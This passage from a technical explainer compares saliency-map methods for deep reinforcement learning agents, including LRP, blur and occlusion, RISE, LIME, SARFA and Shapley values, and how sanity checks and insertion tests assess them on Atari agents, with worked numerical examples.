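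Relevances can rank pixels differently from gradients. Suppose the output is 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The derivatives are 2 and 1, so the first pixel has the larger derivative. The relevances are 2 and 3, which add up to the output of 5, so the second pixel has the larger relevance. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how quickly the output would change with each pixel, while relevance measures how much each pixel contributes to the current output.

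In practice, researchers choose among several sharing rules, and the choice affects the map. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 6 and −2, and has a relevance of 4. The basic rule gives its inputs relevances of 6 and −2. A common alternative, the αβ-rule, shares out positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β:

| Rule | Relevance of the input that contributed 6 | Relevance of the input that contributed −2 |
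|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | −4 |

Every row adds up to 4, so we can't use the requirement that relevance is conserved to decide which one is right. Beylier and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 0 for Atari games, so their maps can show what supported the output but not what counted against it.

The layer nearest the image needs a different rule. Atari backgrounds are often black, and a black pixel has a brightness of 0, so it contributes nothing and the basic rule always gives it zero relevance. Beylier and colleagues share relevance in this layer in proportion to the squared weights. This ignores brightness, so empty parts of the screen can receive relevance.

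### The blur method on one frame

Greydanus and colleagues developed their method because they found gradient maps of Atari agents generally poor. For one frame of Pong, it works as follows:

1. Shrink and crop the frame to 80 by 80 grey pixels, run the network, and record the logits.
2. Make a blurred copy B of the whole frame, using a Gaussian blur with a width (standard deviation) of 3 pixels.
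3. Choose a point (i, j) and blend the two pictures around it.
4. Run the network on the blended frame and record the new logits.
5. Take half the squared change in the logits as the score for that point.
6. Move five pixels along and repeat steps 3 to 5 until the points cover the frame.
7. Enlarge the resulting grid of scores to the size of the original image and add it as a colour.

The blend in step 3 is

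I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a mask that fades with distance from the chosen point, following a Gaussian curve with a variance of 25. If its peak is 1, the mask is about 0.61 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.14 at 10. The picture is thus fully blurred at the point, and the blur fades out without leaving an edge.

The score in step 5 is

S(i, j) = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)²

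where uₐ is the logit for action a on the original frame and u′ₐ the logit on the blended one. Suppose, to keep the numbers short, that the logits for up, stay and down are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 0.9 and −0.8. The differences are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.2, so the score is ½ × (0.64 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.42. If blurring an empty corner changes only the first logit, by 0.1, the score there is 0.005. To map the state value instead, Greydanus and colleagues use ½(V − V′)². They usually show the policy's map in blue and the value's map in red.

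A spacing of five pixels gives a grid of 16 by 16 points, so the map takes 256 network runs in addition to the original one. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400. Using the grid loses little detail because neighbouring blurs overlap.

This method is closely related to gradients. For a small enough blur, the change in the logits is approximately the Jacobian multiplied by the change in the image, I′ − I, so the score also measures a derivative, but only in the direction of a local blur. In the two-pixel example, a blur that dims both pixels equally has the same effect on both networks, so they receive the same score despite their different gradients. Greydanus and colleagues suggest that restricting the direction in this way makes their maps easier to interpret.

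Blurring a uniform area doesn't change it, so I′ − I and the saliency score are both exactly 0 there, even if the network relies on that area. For example, if a driving agent accelerates because the road ahead is clear, a blur map can't highlight the clear road.

### Why hiding something can add something

Earlier perturbation methods replaced part of the picture with a plain square. In *occlusion*, a patch of one colour slides across the image, and each pixel under the patch scores

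S(p) = f(I) − f(I′)

where I′ is the image with the patch in place. Unlike the blur score, this has a sign. It is positive if hiding the patch lowers the output and negative if hiding it raises the output.

A plain square can distort the result because it is also an object, with a colour and four sharp edges. Greydanus and colleagues point out that a grey square might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. Similarly, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) note in *RISE* that uncovering an oval region on a plain background may lead a classifier to report a balloon.

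The problem can be more serious in games, because their objects are themselves simple coloured shapes. In Breakout, where the agent knocks bricks out of a wall by bouncing a ball off a paddle, the background is black, so blacking out part of the wall produces a picture of a wall with a hole in it. If the output changes, the score doesn't show whether the cause was the missing bricks or the new gap. A patch over the black background changes nothing, so occlusion with black, like blurring, can't show whether some parts of the image matter.

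Blurring adds fewer edges but may remove too little information. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often fill in the details of a small blurred region from what remains. A blurred ball in Pong is still a pale smudge centred on the ball's true position, and a network could locate it almost as well as before. A low score could mean either that the ball is unimportant or that the network could still locate it.

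Neither kind of change produces a frame that could appear in the game. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's output may not be well defined for such images, because its training did not determine how it should respond to them. Gradients have a more severe form of the same problem.

### RISE and LIME: many changes at once

Sliding a patch tests one region at a time, which can miss information that appears in two places. If either of two objects is enough for the network to choose "up", hiding only one changes nothing, so neither gets a high score. RISE and LIME hide several regions at once, in random combinations.

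RISE multiplies the image by N random masks, Mₙ, and averages the results:

S(p) = (1 / (qN)) Σₙ f(I ⊙ Mₙ) · Mₙ(p)

Here q is the probability that a mask keeps a given region, and Mₙ(p) is 1 if mask n leaves pixel p visible and 0 if the mask blacks it out. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if we ignore the intermediate values at the edges of the masks, a pixel's score is the average output over the masks that keep it.

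Suppose the output is 0.8 when the ball is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden, and no other region affects it. With q = 0.5, the ball scores 0.8. The scoreboard scores 0.5, because the ball is visible in half of the masks that keep the scoreboard. Since an irrelevant region does not score 0, a region's score is informative only when compared with the scores of other regions.

To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues start with a small grid, keep or drop each cell at random, enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image, and shift it by a random amount. They don't black out pixels independently because small scattered changes can greatly alter a network's output, and because there would be too many possible masks to sample.

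LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, first divides the image into *superpixels*, which are patches of similar colour. It then blacks out random combinations of them, records the network's output each time, and fits a linear model:

g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_m z_m

Here m is the number of superpixels, and zⱼ is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The fit gives more weight to pictures that resemble the original. The coefficient βⱼ becomes the score of every pixel in superpixel j. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the model as limited to a small number of non-zero coefficients so that a person can read it.

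LIME is in effect a small distillation, training a readable student to imitate the network only on altered versions of one image. The student can be as wrong about the network as a distilled decision tree can. Petsiuk and colleagues object that LIME's superpixels may not capture the right regions. In an Atari game, a ball of a few pixels may end up in the same superpixel as part of the background, and LIME then can't score the ball separately, however many samples the researcher takes.

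### Masking whole objects

Iyer and colleagues proposed object saliency in 2018, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*. As Atrey and colleagues describe the method, it finds objects by comparing the image with stored pictures of them, paints over one object at a time in the background colour, and measures the change in the action value:

S(o) = Q(s, a) − Q(s without o, a)

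Here o is the object and a is the action of interest. Every pixel of the object receives the same score, so the map gives the ball a single score, for example 0.4, instead of showing a bright area near it. The method needs one extra network run per object, and Pong has only a few objects.

Painting over a whole object leaves fewer stray edges than painting over a square patch, and sometimes produces a frame that occurs in the game. Pong sometimes shows no ball, for example, though it always shows the agent's paddle. But even a realistic frame represents a different situation in the game. A frame without a ball looks like a pause between points, so the change in value may reflect the pause.

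The method needs someone to supply a list of objects, as object-centric states do. It can't score anything missing from the list, including the gaps between objects.

### Attention built into the agent

All the methods so far work on an existing network. Another approach is to design the agent so that it produces a map whenever it acts. Two examples from 2019 are *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, by Mott and colleagues, and *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, by Nikulin and colleagues.

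Designs differ, but a typical attention layer takes the grid of cells from the convolutional layers, calculates a score eᵢⱼ for each cell, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖₗ exp(eₖₗ)

The sum over k and l covers all the cells. The rest of the network receives the weighted sum c = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ, where vᵢⱼ is the list of features in cell (i, j). The map consists of the weights, enlarged to the size of the image. An agent can have several such layers. The agent in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, has one map for the policy and another for the state value.

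These maps take almost no computation, and the weights are part of the calculation that leads to the action. But a cell with a large weight can have a small effect. A cell with a weight of 0.7 and a feature value of 0.1 adds 0.07 to the sum, while a cell with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 adds 0.4. The map would still show the first cell as much brighter. Later layers may also make no use of the feature. And since each cell summarises a window of the image, as in Grad-CAM, a bright cell doesn't identify the pixels that mattered.

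Many papers also use the word "attention" for maps made by the other methods, which causes confusion. Beylier and colleagues refer to an agent's "attention" throughout, although their main maps come from LRP and their Atari agents have no attention layer.

### Cost, access and sharpness

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, what the researcher must be able to see, and how fine a pattern they can show:

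| Method | Extra computation for one map | Access needed | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One backward pass | Network's internals | Single pixels, but noisy |
| SmoothGrad | One forward and backward pass per noisy copy | Network's internals | Single pixels, less noisy |
| Grad-CAM | One partial backward pass | Network's internals | Cells of a coarse grid |
| LRP | One backward pass | Network's internals | Single pixels, usually sharp |
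| Occlusion, blur | One run per position | Inputs and outputs | About the size of the patch or blur |
| RISE | One run per mask, often thousands | Inputs and outputs | Smooth regions |
| LIME | One run per sample, often thousands, plus a linear fit | Inputs and outputs | Superpixels |
| Object masking | One run per object | Inputs, outputs and an object detector | Whole objects |
| Attention | Almost none | An agent designed for it | Cells of a coarse grid |

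Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, timed the perturbation methods on one graphics card, with frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Occlusion took about 11 seconds per map with a patch of one pixel (7,056 network runs) and 2.8 seconds with a patch two pixels wide (1,764 runs), or about 1.6 milliseconds per run. RISE took nearly the same time per run, with 1.5 seconds for 1,000 masks and about 5 seconds for 3,000. For methods that only cover or dim parts of the picture, the time per map therefore depends almost entirely on the number of runs.

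Blurring was slower because making the blurred pictures also takes time. A map took about 23 seconds with a blur at every pixel and 2.6 seconds with one at every third pixel. The time for LIME depended heavily on how the image was divided. The slowest setting took under 4 seconds with one segmentation method and almost 34 seconds with another.

A few seconds per map adds up over a whole episode. Greydanus and colleagues made videos of whole episodes of 2,000 frames, and at 2.6 seconds per frame, one video would take nearly an hour and a half. Huber and colleagues limited their main experiments to settings that took no more than about three seconds per map, even though slower settings often did better on their measure of faithfulness.

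A perturbation method takes longer, but it works on any agent that a researcher can run, whatever its architecture. The agent must provide numerical outputs such as logits or action values. If it outputs only its chosen action, most small changes to the image won't change that action, and the map will be almost entirely blank.

Sharpness is harder to compare because it depends on settings as well as on the method. Beylier and colleagues preferred LRP because its maps are typically sharper and more concentrated on objects than gradient maps, and take less computation than perturbation maps. A sharp map is easier to read, but sharpness is not evidence of faithfulness, because a map of the image's edges would be very sharp and contain no information about the network.

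### The same methods in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still uses these older techniques, but uses the maps differently. Beylier and colleagues turn the maps into numbers they can track throughout training. They use LRP for their main results and repeat the key ones with gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of the blur method that measures changes in the last hidden layer instead of the logits.

Their procedure first passes relevance from the output to the last hidden layer and keeps the units that together hold at least 90% of it. It then passes relevance from each of those units to the pixels and adds up the relevance each object receives. Suppose two units have relevances of 3 and 1, and the ball receives 20% of the first unit's relevance and 60% of the second's. The ball's total is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.2, or 30% of the total relevance of 4. Averaging over 50 labelled inputs gives one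 number per object. Because the inputs stay the same throughout training, a change in that number must come from a change in the network.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use a gradient map to train an agent rather than to explain one. They calculate the gradient of the action value with respect to the image, keep the pixels with the largest gradients and mask the rest. They then train the part of the network that processes images so that its output for the masked image helps predict what will happen after an action and which action led from one observation to the next.

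## Which part of the agent's output does a saliency map explain?

The obvious output to map for an image classifier is the score of the label it chose. An agent has several candidates, including the logits, the state value, the action value of the chosen action, and the amount by which that action value exceeds those of the other actions. Each gives a different map of the same frame, and all of them can be correct.

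### The actor's map and the critic's map

The actor's map, made from the logits, can look very different from the critic's map, made from the state value. Greydanus and colleagues found that when a Space Invaders agent lined up a shot, its new target was bright on the actor's map, while the critic's map was still bright around an alien the agent had just destroyed. The new target became bright on the critic's map when the agent fired, which they attribute to the approaching reward. In Breakout, the trained agent's actor map was bright around the ball and the paddle, while its critic map was bright in the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the wall to score quickly.

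A critic's saliency map can be blank even when a wrong action would lose the game. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) describes a perfect player of noughts and crosses facing a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the state value is 0 in every position, and no square contributes to it. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent must block or lose, and its move depends on those two squares.

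### Three pixels and two actions

Even the actor's map can highlight things that have no effect on the agent's choice. Suppose a frame has only three pixels: a ball with brightness 1.0, a paddle with brightness 0.5, and a printed score with brightness 0.2. The network computes two logits:

left = 2 × ball + paddle + 3 × score

right = ball + 3 × score

Blacking out one pixel at a time gives these results:

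| Frame | Logit for left | Logit for right | Half the squared change | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 1.6 | – | 0.82 |
| Ball hidden | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Paddle hidden | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.125 | 0.73 |
| Score hidden | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The fourth column is the measure used in the blur method, and it is higher for the printed score than for the paddle. But hiding the score lowers both logits by 0.6, and softmax depends only on the difference between them, so the probability of moving left does not change. The map accurately shows what changes the logits, but it is misleading as an explanation of why the agent prefers left.

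Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. But adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the policy. Training adjusts the actor through its probabilities, so it doesn't directly constrain this shared amount, and some bright regions on a logit map may reflect accidental changes in it that don't affect the policy.

### State value or advantage?

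In a DQN, the amount common to all the outputs does have a meaning, because each output is an action value, the sum of the state value and the action's advantage. If the two outputs in the example were action values instead of logits, the printed score would add 0.6 to both, raising the return the agent expects without changing which action it prefers. A saliency map of Q shows influence on the expected return and influence on the preferred action without distinguishing them.

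The state value is often by far the larger part of an action's value. Wang and colleagues found that a trained agent's average state value in Seaquest was about 15, while the average gap between the values of its best and second-best actions was about 0.04. If hiding an object lowered every action value by 1%, the values would change by about 0.15, nearly four times that gap, but the agent would still choose the same action.

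If an agent always takes its best action, a map of the chosen action's value is the same as a map of the state value. A map of the chosen action's advantage would be blank, because that advantage is always 0. To explain why the agent prefers that action, the map has to compare it with the alternatives.

The dueling network of Wang and colleagues does this by subtracting the average advantage over all actions. In the three-pixel example, the average action value is 2.35, so moving left is 0.75 above average. Hiding the ball lowers this advantage by 0.5, hiding the paddle lowers it by 0.25, and hiding the score has no effect. But the action value of left falls by 2.0 for the ball, 0.5 for the paddle and 0.6 for the score, which again ranks the score above the paddle.

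Without the subtraction, the network could divide Q between its two branches in any number of ways. For example, adding 10 to the state value and taking 10 from every advantage leaves all the action values unchanged. A map of the raw advantage branch could therefore highlight something that affects all actions equally.

An ordinary DQN has no separate branches for state value and advantage, but subtracting the average action value from an action's value gives its advantage. Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps on DQNs, using the advantage to measure the preference between actions and the action value to measure the state value.

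### SARFA: only what matters for the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, introduced SARFA ("specific and relevant feature attribution"), a method for explaining the chosen action. Their first example is a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this tactic, but removing it makes every move worse, so it is bright on maps of the state value or of the chosen move's action value. A black pawn also plays no part, but removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive. This changes the policy, so the pawn is bright on maps that cover all the actions.

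SARFA handles the queen and the pawn with separate terms. The term for *specificity* measures how much hiding a feature lowers the chosen action's standing relative to the others. It converts the action values into probabilities with softmax and takes the difference:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Here â is the chosen action and s′ is the state with the feature hidden. Removing the queen lowers all the action values by similar amounts, so Δp is close to 0.

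The term for *relevance* measures whether hiding the feature reshuffles the other actions. It leaves out the chosen action, applies softmax to the rest, and compares the probabilities before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they move apart. The relevance is

K = 1 / (1 + D)

Removing the pawn makes one of the other moves much more attractive, so D rises and K falls. The saliency score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

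S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In the three-pixel example, hiding the ball lowers the probability of left by 0.195. Only one other action remains, so the relative probabilities of the remaining actions can't change, and D is 0 and K is 1. The ball's saliency is therefore 2 × 0.195 / 1.195, or about 0.33. The paddle's is about 0.16 and the printed score's is 0. Huber and colleagues likewise found that none of the SARFA maps they looked at for Atari games marked the in-game score as relevant, though the other methods regularly did.

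Relevance affects the saliency score less than its equal place in the formula suggests. Suppose hiding a feature lowers the chosen action's probability by 0.2 and shifts the odds between two other actions from even to nine to one. D is then about 0.37 and K about 0.73, which gives a score of 0.31, compared with 0.33 if those odds had stayed even. D would have to reach 6 to halve the score from 0.33.

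The appendix of Huber and colleagues' paper gives a different formula, in which K equals D. With that formula, the ball and the paddle in the example would both score 0, and a feature could score highly only by disturbing the other actions, which is the opposite of what Puri and colleagues intended. This may be a misprint, but anyone implementing SARFA should use the original formula.

SARFA also depends on the units of reward. If two action values differ by 0.04, softmax makes the better action only 1.04 times as probable as the other, so Δp barely changes even when hiding an object removes the whole gap. Multiplying every reward by 100 would leave the best policy unchanged but could give a very different map. SARFA's formula lacks the temperature that Rusu and colleagues used in distillation to magnify small gaps.

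To test the combination of the two terms, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. The harmonic mean of the terms identified those pieces better than either term alone or their ordinary average, geometric mean or minimum. This is good evidence that the maps match expert judgement about chess, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because Stockfish may find the right move in a different way from a person.

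### Shapley values: sharing credit between features

Like RISE and LIME, Shapley values test features in combination instead of one at a time. They come from a 1953 paper in game theory and take account of every combination of known and hidden features. Suppose we reveal the features to the agent one by one in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment we reveal it:

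φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

Here n is the number of features, C runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. The credits add up to the difference between the output when all features are known and the output when none are. Two features get equal credit if they always change the output by the same amount when added to the same set of other features, and a feature that never changes the output gets none. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these requirements and one further condition, about combining games.

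Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) give the example of a self-driving car in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. A sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. A sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car turns right and then left. Suppose the car can choose correctly from either the arrow or the distance, and turns at random if it can see neither. Hiding just one of them changes nothing, so a method that hides one feature at a time gives both a score of 0. Shapley values instead give each a credit of 0.25, averaged over the two orders in which we can reveal them, because whichever we reveal first raises the probability of the correct turn from 0.5 to 1 and the other adds nothing.

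Shapley values still require a choice of output, and Beechey and colleagues distinguish three:

- *Behaviour* is the probability of an action.
- *Outcome* is the return the agent would actually collect if it had to act in this state without some of the features.
- *Prediction* is an estimate of the return, such as a critic's output, assuming that the agent itself still sees everything.

The car loses 1 point per turn and gains 10 for reaching its destination. At the first junction, both directions lead there by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip. The arrow and the distance get equal credit in every case:

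| Question | Credit to each feature, first junction | Credit to each feature, second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: why this turn? | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: what does the sign contribute to the return? | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: why this estimate of the return? | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn, but the return is 8 with or without it. The sign gets negative credit for the prediction because 8 is below 8.5, the average over the two junctions. At the second junction, the return is 9 with the sign and averages 4 without it.

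The credits can also have opposite signs for good reason. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, an agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct. This clue gets large positive credit for the agent's next guess and for its outcome, because it rules out some possible codes. It gets large negative credit for the predicted return, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of 0 would have left only one. Someone who saw only the credit for the predicted return could easily conclude that the clue had hurt the agent.

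Several earlier studies computed Shapley values for an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues warn against treating such results as explanations of behaviour, and the same warning applies to a critic's saliency map. The network also doesn't output the return the agent would collect with less information, so to explain an outcome, a researcher has to run the agent in its environment or calculate that return from the rules.

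Even correct definitions don't prevent mistakes in interpretation. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues reported that a taxi's vertical coordinate contributed more to its performance than its horizontal one in a certain state. They explained that a taxi that didn't know its row might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place and lose points. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values, which means they had given a convincing explanation of an incorrect result.

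### What does the agent do with half an observation?

To calculate v(C), we need to know what the agent would do with some of its features missing, but its network always takes a full set of inputs. Beechey and colleagues consider several solutions:

- Training a new policy on each subset of features gives a policy for a different problem, which may have little connection to the original agent.
- Replacing missing features with a fixed value assumes that the network treats this value as "unknown", but nothing in its training taught it to. Blacking out part of an image has the same weakness.
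- *Marginal* averaging fills in the missing features from other states the agent visits and averages the results. This can combine values that never occur together, such as an arrow pointing right and a distance of 2 miles.
- *Conditional* averaging uses only real states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. Beechey and colleagues prefer this option.

The choice between marginal and conditional averaging can change which feature gets the credit. Suppose the car's network uses only the arrow and ignores the distance. Marginal averaging gives the arrow all the credit, 0.5, and the distance none. Conditional averaging gives each 0.25, because 10 miles occurs only with a right arrow, so the distance predicts the turn as well as the arrow does. Conditional averaging would give the same result for a network that used only the distance.

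Conditional averaging therefore measures how much a feature reveals about the agent's action, whether or not the network uses that feature. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a faithful account of the network. Beechey and colleagues reply that real networks tend to use every feature to some extent, and that a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. Both points are fair, but conditional averaging still can't distinguish the two cars.

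With conditional averaging, a feature's credits also can't be averaged over states to give a global explanation. Over all the states the agent visits, every feature's average credit for behaviour or prediction is exactly 0, because the credits measure departures from the average. In the table, the two values for prediction, −0.25 and 0.25, cancel out.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, as near the limit, so exact calculation is infeasible for the thousands of pixels in an Atari frame. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train one model to predict the agent's behaviour on partial inputs and another to predict the Shapley values. This spreads the computation over many states, but the explanation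 then depends on how accurate those models are.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reduces the number of features instead. A convolutional network compresses four Atari frames into 16 numbers, and Shapley values divide the credit among them. This makes the calculation manageable, but the numbers are learned summaries of the image, not objects such as a ball or a ghost, so someone still has to work out what each one represents. One of the paper's Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout the recorded games, and its Shapley values were correctly close to 0, because hiding features from an agent that always does the same thing can't change its behaviour.

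### Frames and memory

The choice of input raises a similar problem. A gradient map of a DQN has a separate layer for each of the four stacked frames, and combining them into a single picture hides whether the network depended on where the ball is now or where it was a moment ago. Perturbation methods also require choosing which frames to blur. Blurring the ball in all four hides both its position and its movement, while blurring only the latest leaves three earlier positions from which the network could infer the current one.

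A recurrent agent is harder to explain with a saliency map because its memory is not an image. Greydanus and colleagues used agents that store memory in a layer of 256 units with no spatial arrangement, so there is no region to blur. They instead shrank all the memory values by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. This gives one number per frame, which shows when memory matters but not what the agent remembers.

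In Pong and Breakout, the policy was most sensitive to this change just before the ball reached the paddle. The result for Space Invaders was less clear. Greydanus and colleagues call the results preliminary and point out that the policy may be most sensitive to *any* disturbance at that moment, so the peak doesn't establish that the agent relies on its memory of the ball's path to time its shot. This is a strong objection, since the choice of action matters most just before contact. One way to test it would be to shrink the features computed from the current image by 1% in the same frames. If the policy changed just as much, the peak would not be specific to memory.

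## Do saliency maps reflect what the network has learned and uses?

Even a saliency map of the right output can describe the network poorly. Nobody has a correct map of a trained agent to compare against, so researchers test maps indirectly. One test, the sanity check, changes the network and checks whether the map changes too. Another, the insertion test, shows the network only the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how much of the original output returns.

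### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues designed the sanity check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the weights of its output layer with random numbers, and computed the map again. They repeated this one layer at a time, moving towards the input, until all the weights were random. A map that still looks the same can't depend on anything the network learned.

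Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed a lot when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in a picture without a neural network. This failure is hard to spot by eye because an outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the label "bird".

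Another method, gradient times input, multiplies each pixel's derivative by its brightness. Its maps still showed the bird after several layers were randomized, because the outline came from the image itself, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues found this effect especially strong for handwritten digits, where the background is zero. Many Atari frames also have black backgrounds, so gradient times input will tend to show the game's objects whatever the network has learned. One version of LRP is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms.

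In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. The network matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training images but could only guess on new ones. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed clearly from those of a network trained on the true labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit.

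### The sanity check on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied the layer-by-layer check to five perturbation methods: occlusion, Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and took 1,000 states from each game. For every state, they randomised the network's five layers from the output down and compared each new map with the original, using three similarity measures.

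Most of the methods produced maps that clearly depended on the learned weights. The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed relatively little when the output layer's weights were randomized. That layer turns the network's internal features into action values, so a map that explains a choice of action should depend heavily on it.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues altered the blur method in two ways. Blacking out circles instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of adding up the squared changes for all actions, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

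These results suggest that the original score measures how much the outputs change overall. If hiding the ball strongly disturbs the last hidden layer, some action values will change whatever the output weights are, so the sum of squared changes is large whether the output layer is trained or random. The change in a single action's value depends much more on that action's own weights. This supports Puri and colleagues' criticism that maps covering all actions aren't specific to the action the agent chose.

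LIME also looked suspicious on one of the three measures, which compares the edges in two maps. This is probably an artefact, because LIME divides a given frame into the same superpixels every time, so the borders stay in place even when the superpixels' scores change completely.

### How much should a map change?

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the sanity check as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that maps of random noise get excellent scores. Two independent noise maps never resemble each other, so they score as a large change even though they contain no information about the network. Gradient maps are also noisy, which may explain part of their success on the check.

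A faithful map also shouldn't change completely when we replace the weights in the upper layers. If the lower layers of a Pong network don't respond to the printed score, the output can't depend on the score whatever the upper layers' weights are, and a correct map will leave the score dark before and after the change. Some resemblance between the two maps is therefore a sign of accuracy.

Binder and colleagues compared the sanity check with a test that replaces parts of an image with blurred copies and measures the effect on a classifier. Maps from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less than gradient maps when the network's weights were randomised, but they were substantially better at identifying the regions that affected the classifier's output. Binder and colleagues agree that a good method should depend on the network's weights, but they object to ranking methods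 by how much their maps change, since adding noise to a map would improve its rank.

### Uncovering a frame from the brightest pixel down

The insertion test begins with a fully hidden frame. Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, starting with those the map ranked highest. After each step they ran the network and recorded its output for the action it had chosen on the full frame.

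Suppose the output is 0 for the hidden frame and 1 for the full one, and we record it at the start and after revealing each quarter of the pixels. A good map might give 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.74, and a poor one 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, which average 0.40. Huber and colleagues score maps by the area under the curve, which is essentially this average.

They ran four versions of the test, hiding pixels with either black or random noise and measuring either the action value or the advantage. They divided each action value by its value on the full frame to get the normalised Q-value, but did not normalise the advantage.

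Before the comparison, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings for the methods on 10 sample states and chose settings that did well on a combination of all four versions. The results therefore describe methods tuned for this test, and a map with default settings could do much worse. These are the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, where "random maps" rank the pixels in a random order:

| How the map was made | Q-value, black test | Advantage, black test | Q-value, noise test | Advantage, noise test |
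|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME, best of three versions | 2.83 | 0.94 | 0.67 | −0.36 |
| Random maps | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

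The rows for grey occlusion and for SARFA with blur come from a follow-up experiment. In the main comparison, both methods used black.

With black masking, the best methods scored far higher than random maps. Occlusion scored 3.08 on the normalised Q-value, against 0.53 for random maps, and SARFA scored 1.70 on the advantage, against 0.06. SARFA did only slightly better than random maps on the Q-value, as expected, since it is designed to ignore whatever affects all actions equally. Both methods also beat random maps on their stronger measure in the other three games, though LIME sometimes did even better.

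With noise masking, most of this success disappeared. In the main comparison for Ms. Pac-Man, RISE was the only method to beat random maps on the Q-value. On the advantage, random maps had a higher average than every method on Frostbite (0.40 against at most 0.38) and on Space Invaders (0.89 against at most 0.87). These margins are tiny compared with the standard deviation of the random maps' scores across states (1.2 on Frostbite and 4.2 on Space Invaders), so the results are best read as ties. Even ties are a bad result for these methods, because they were tuned to do well on the test.

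### Changing the colour of the patch

Huber and colleagues suspected that using black to make the maps had caused the methods to fail the noise test, so they repeated occlusion with grey patches and SARFA with blurring. They kept the other settings the same.

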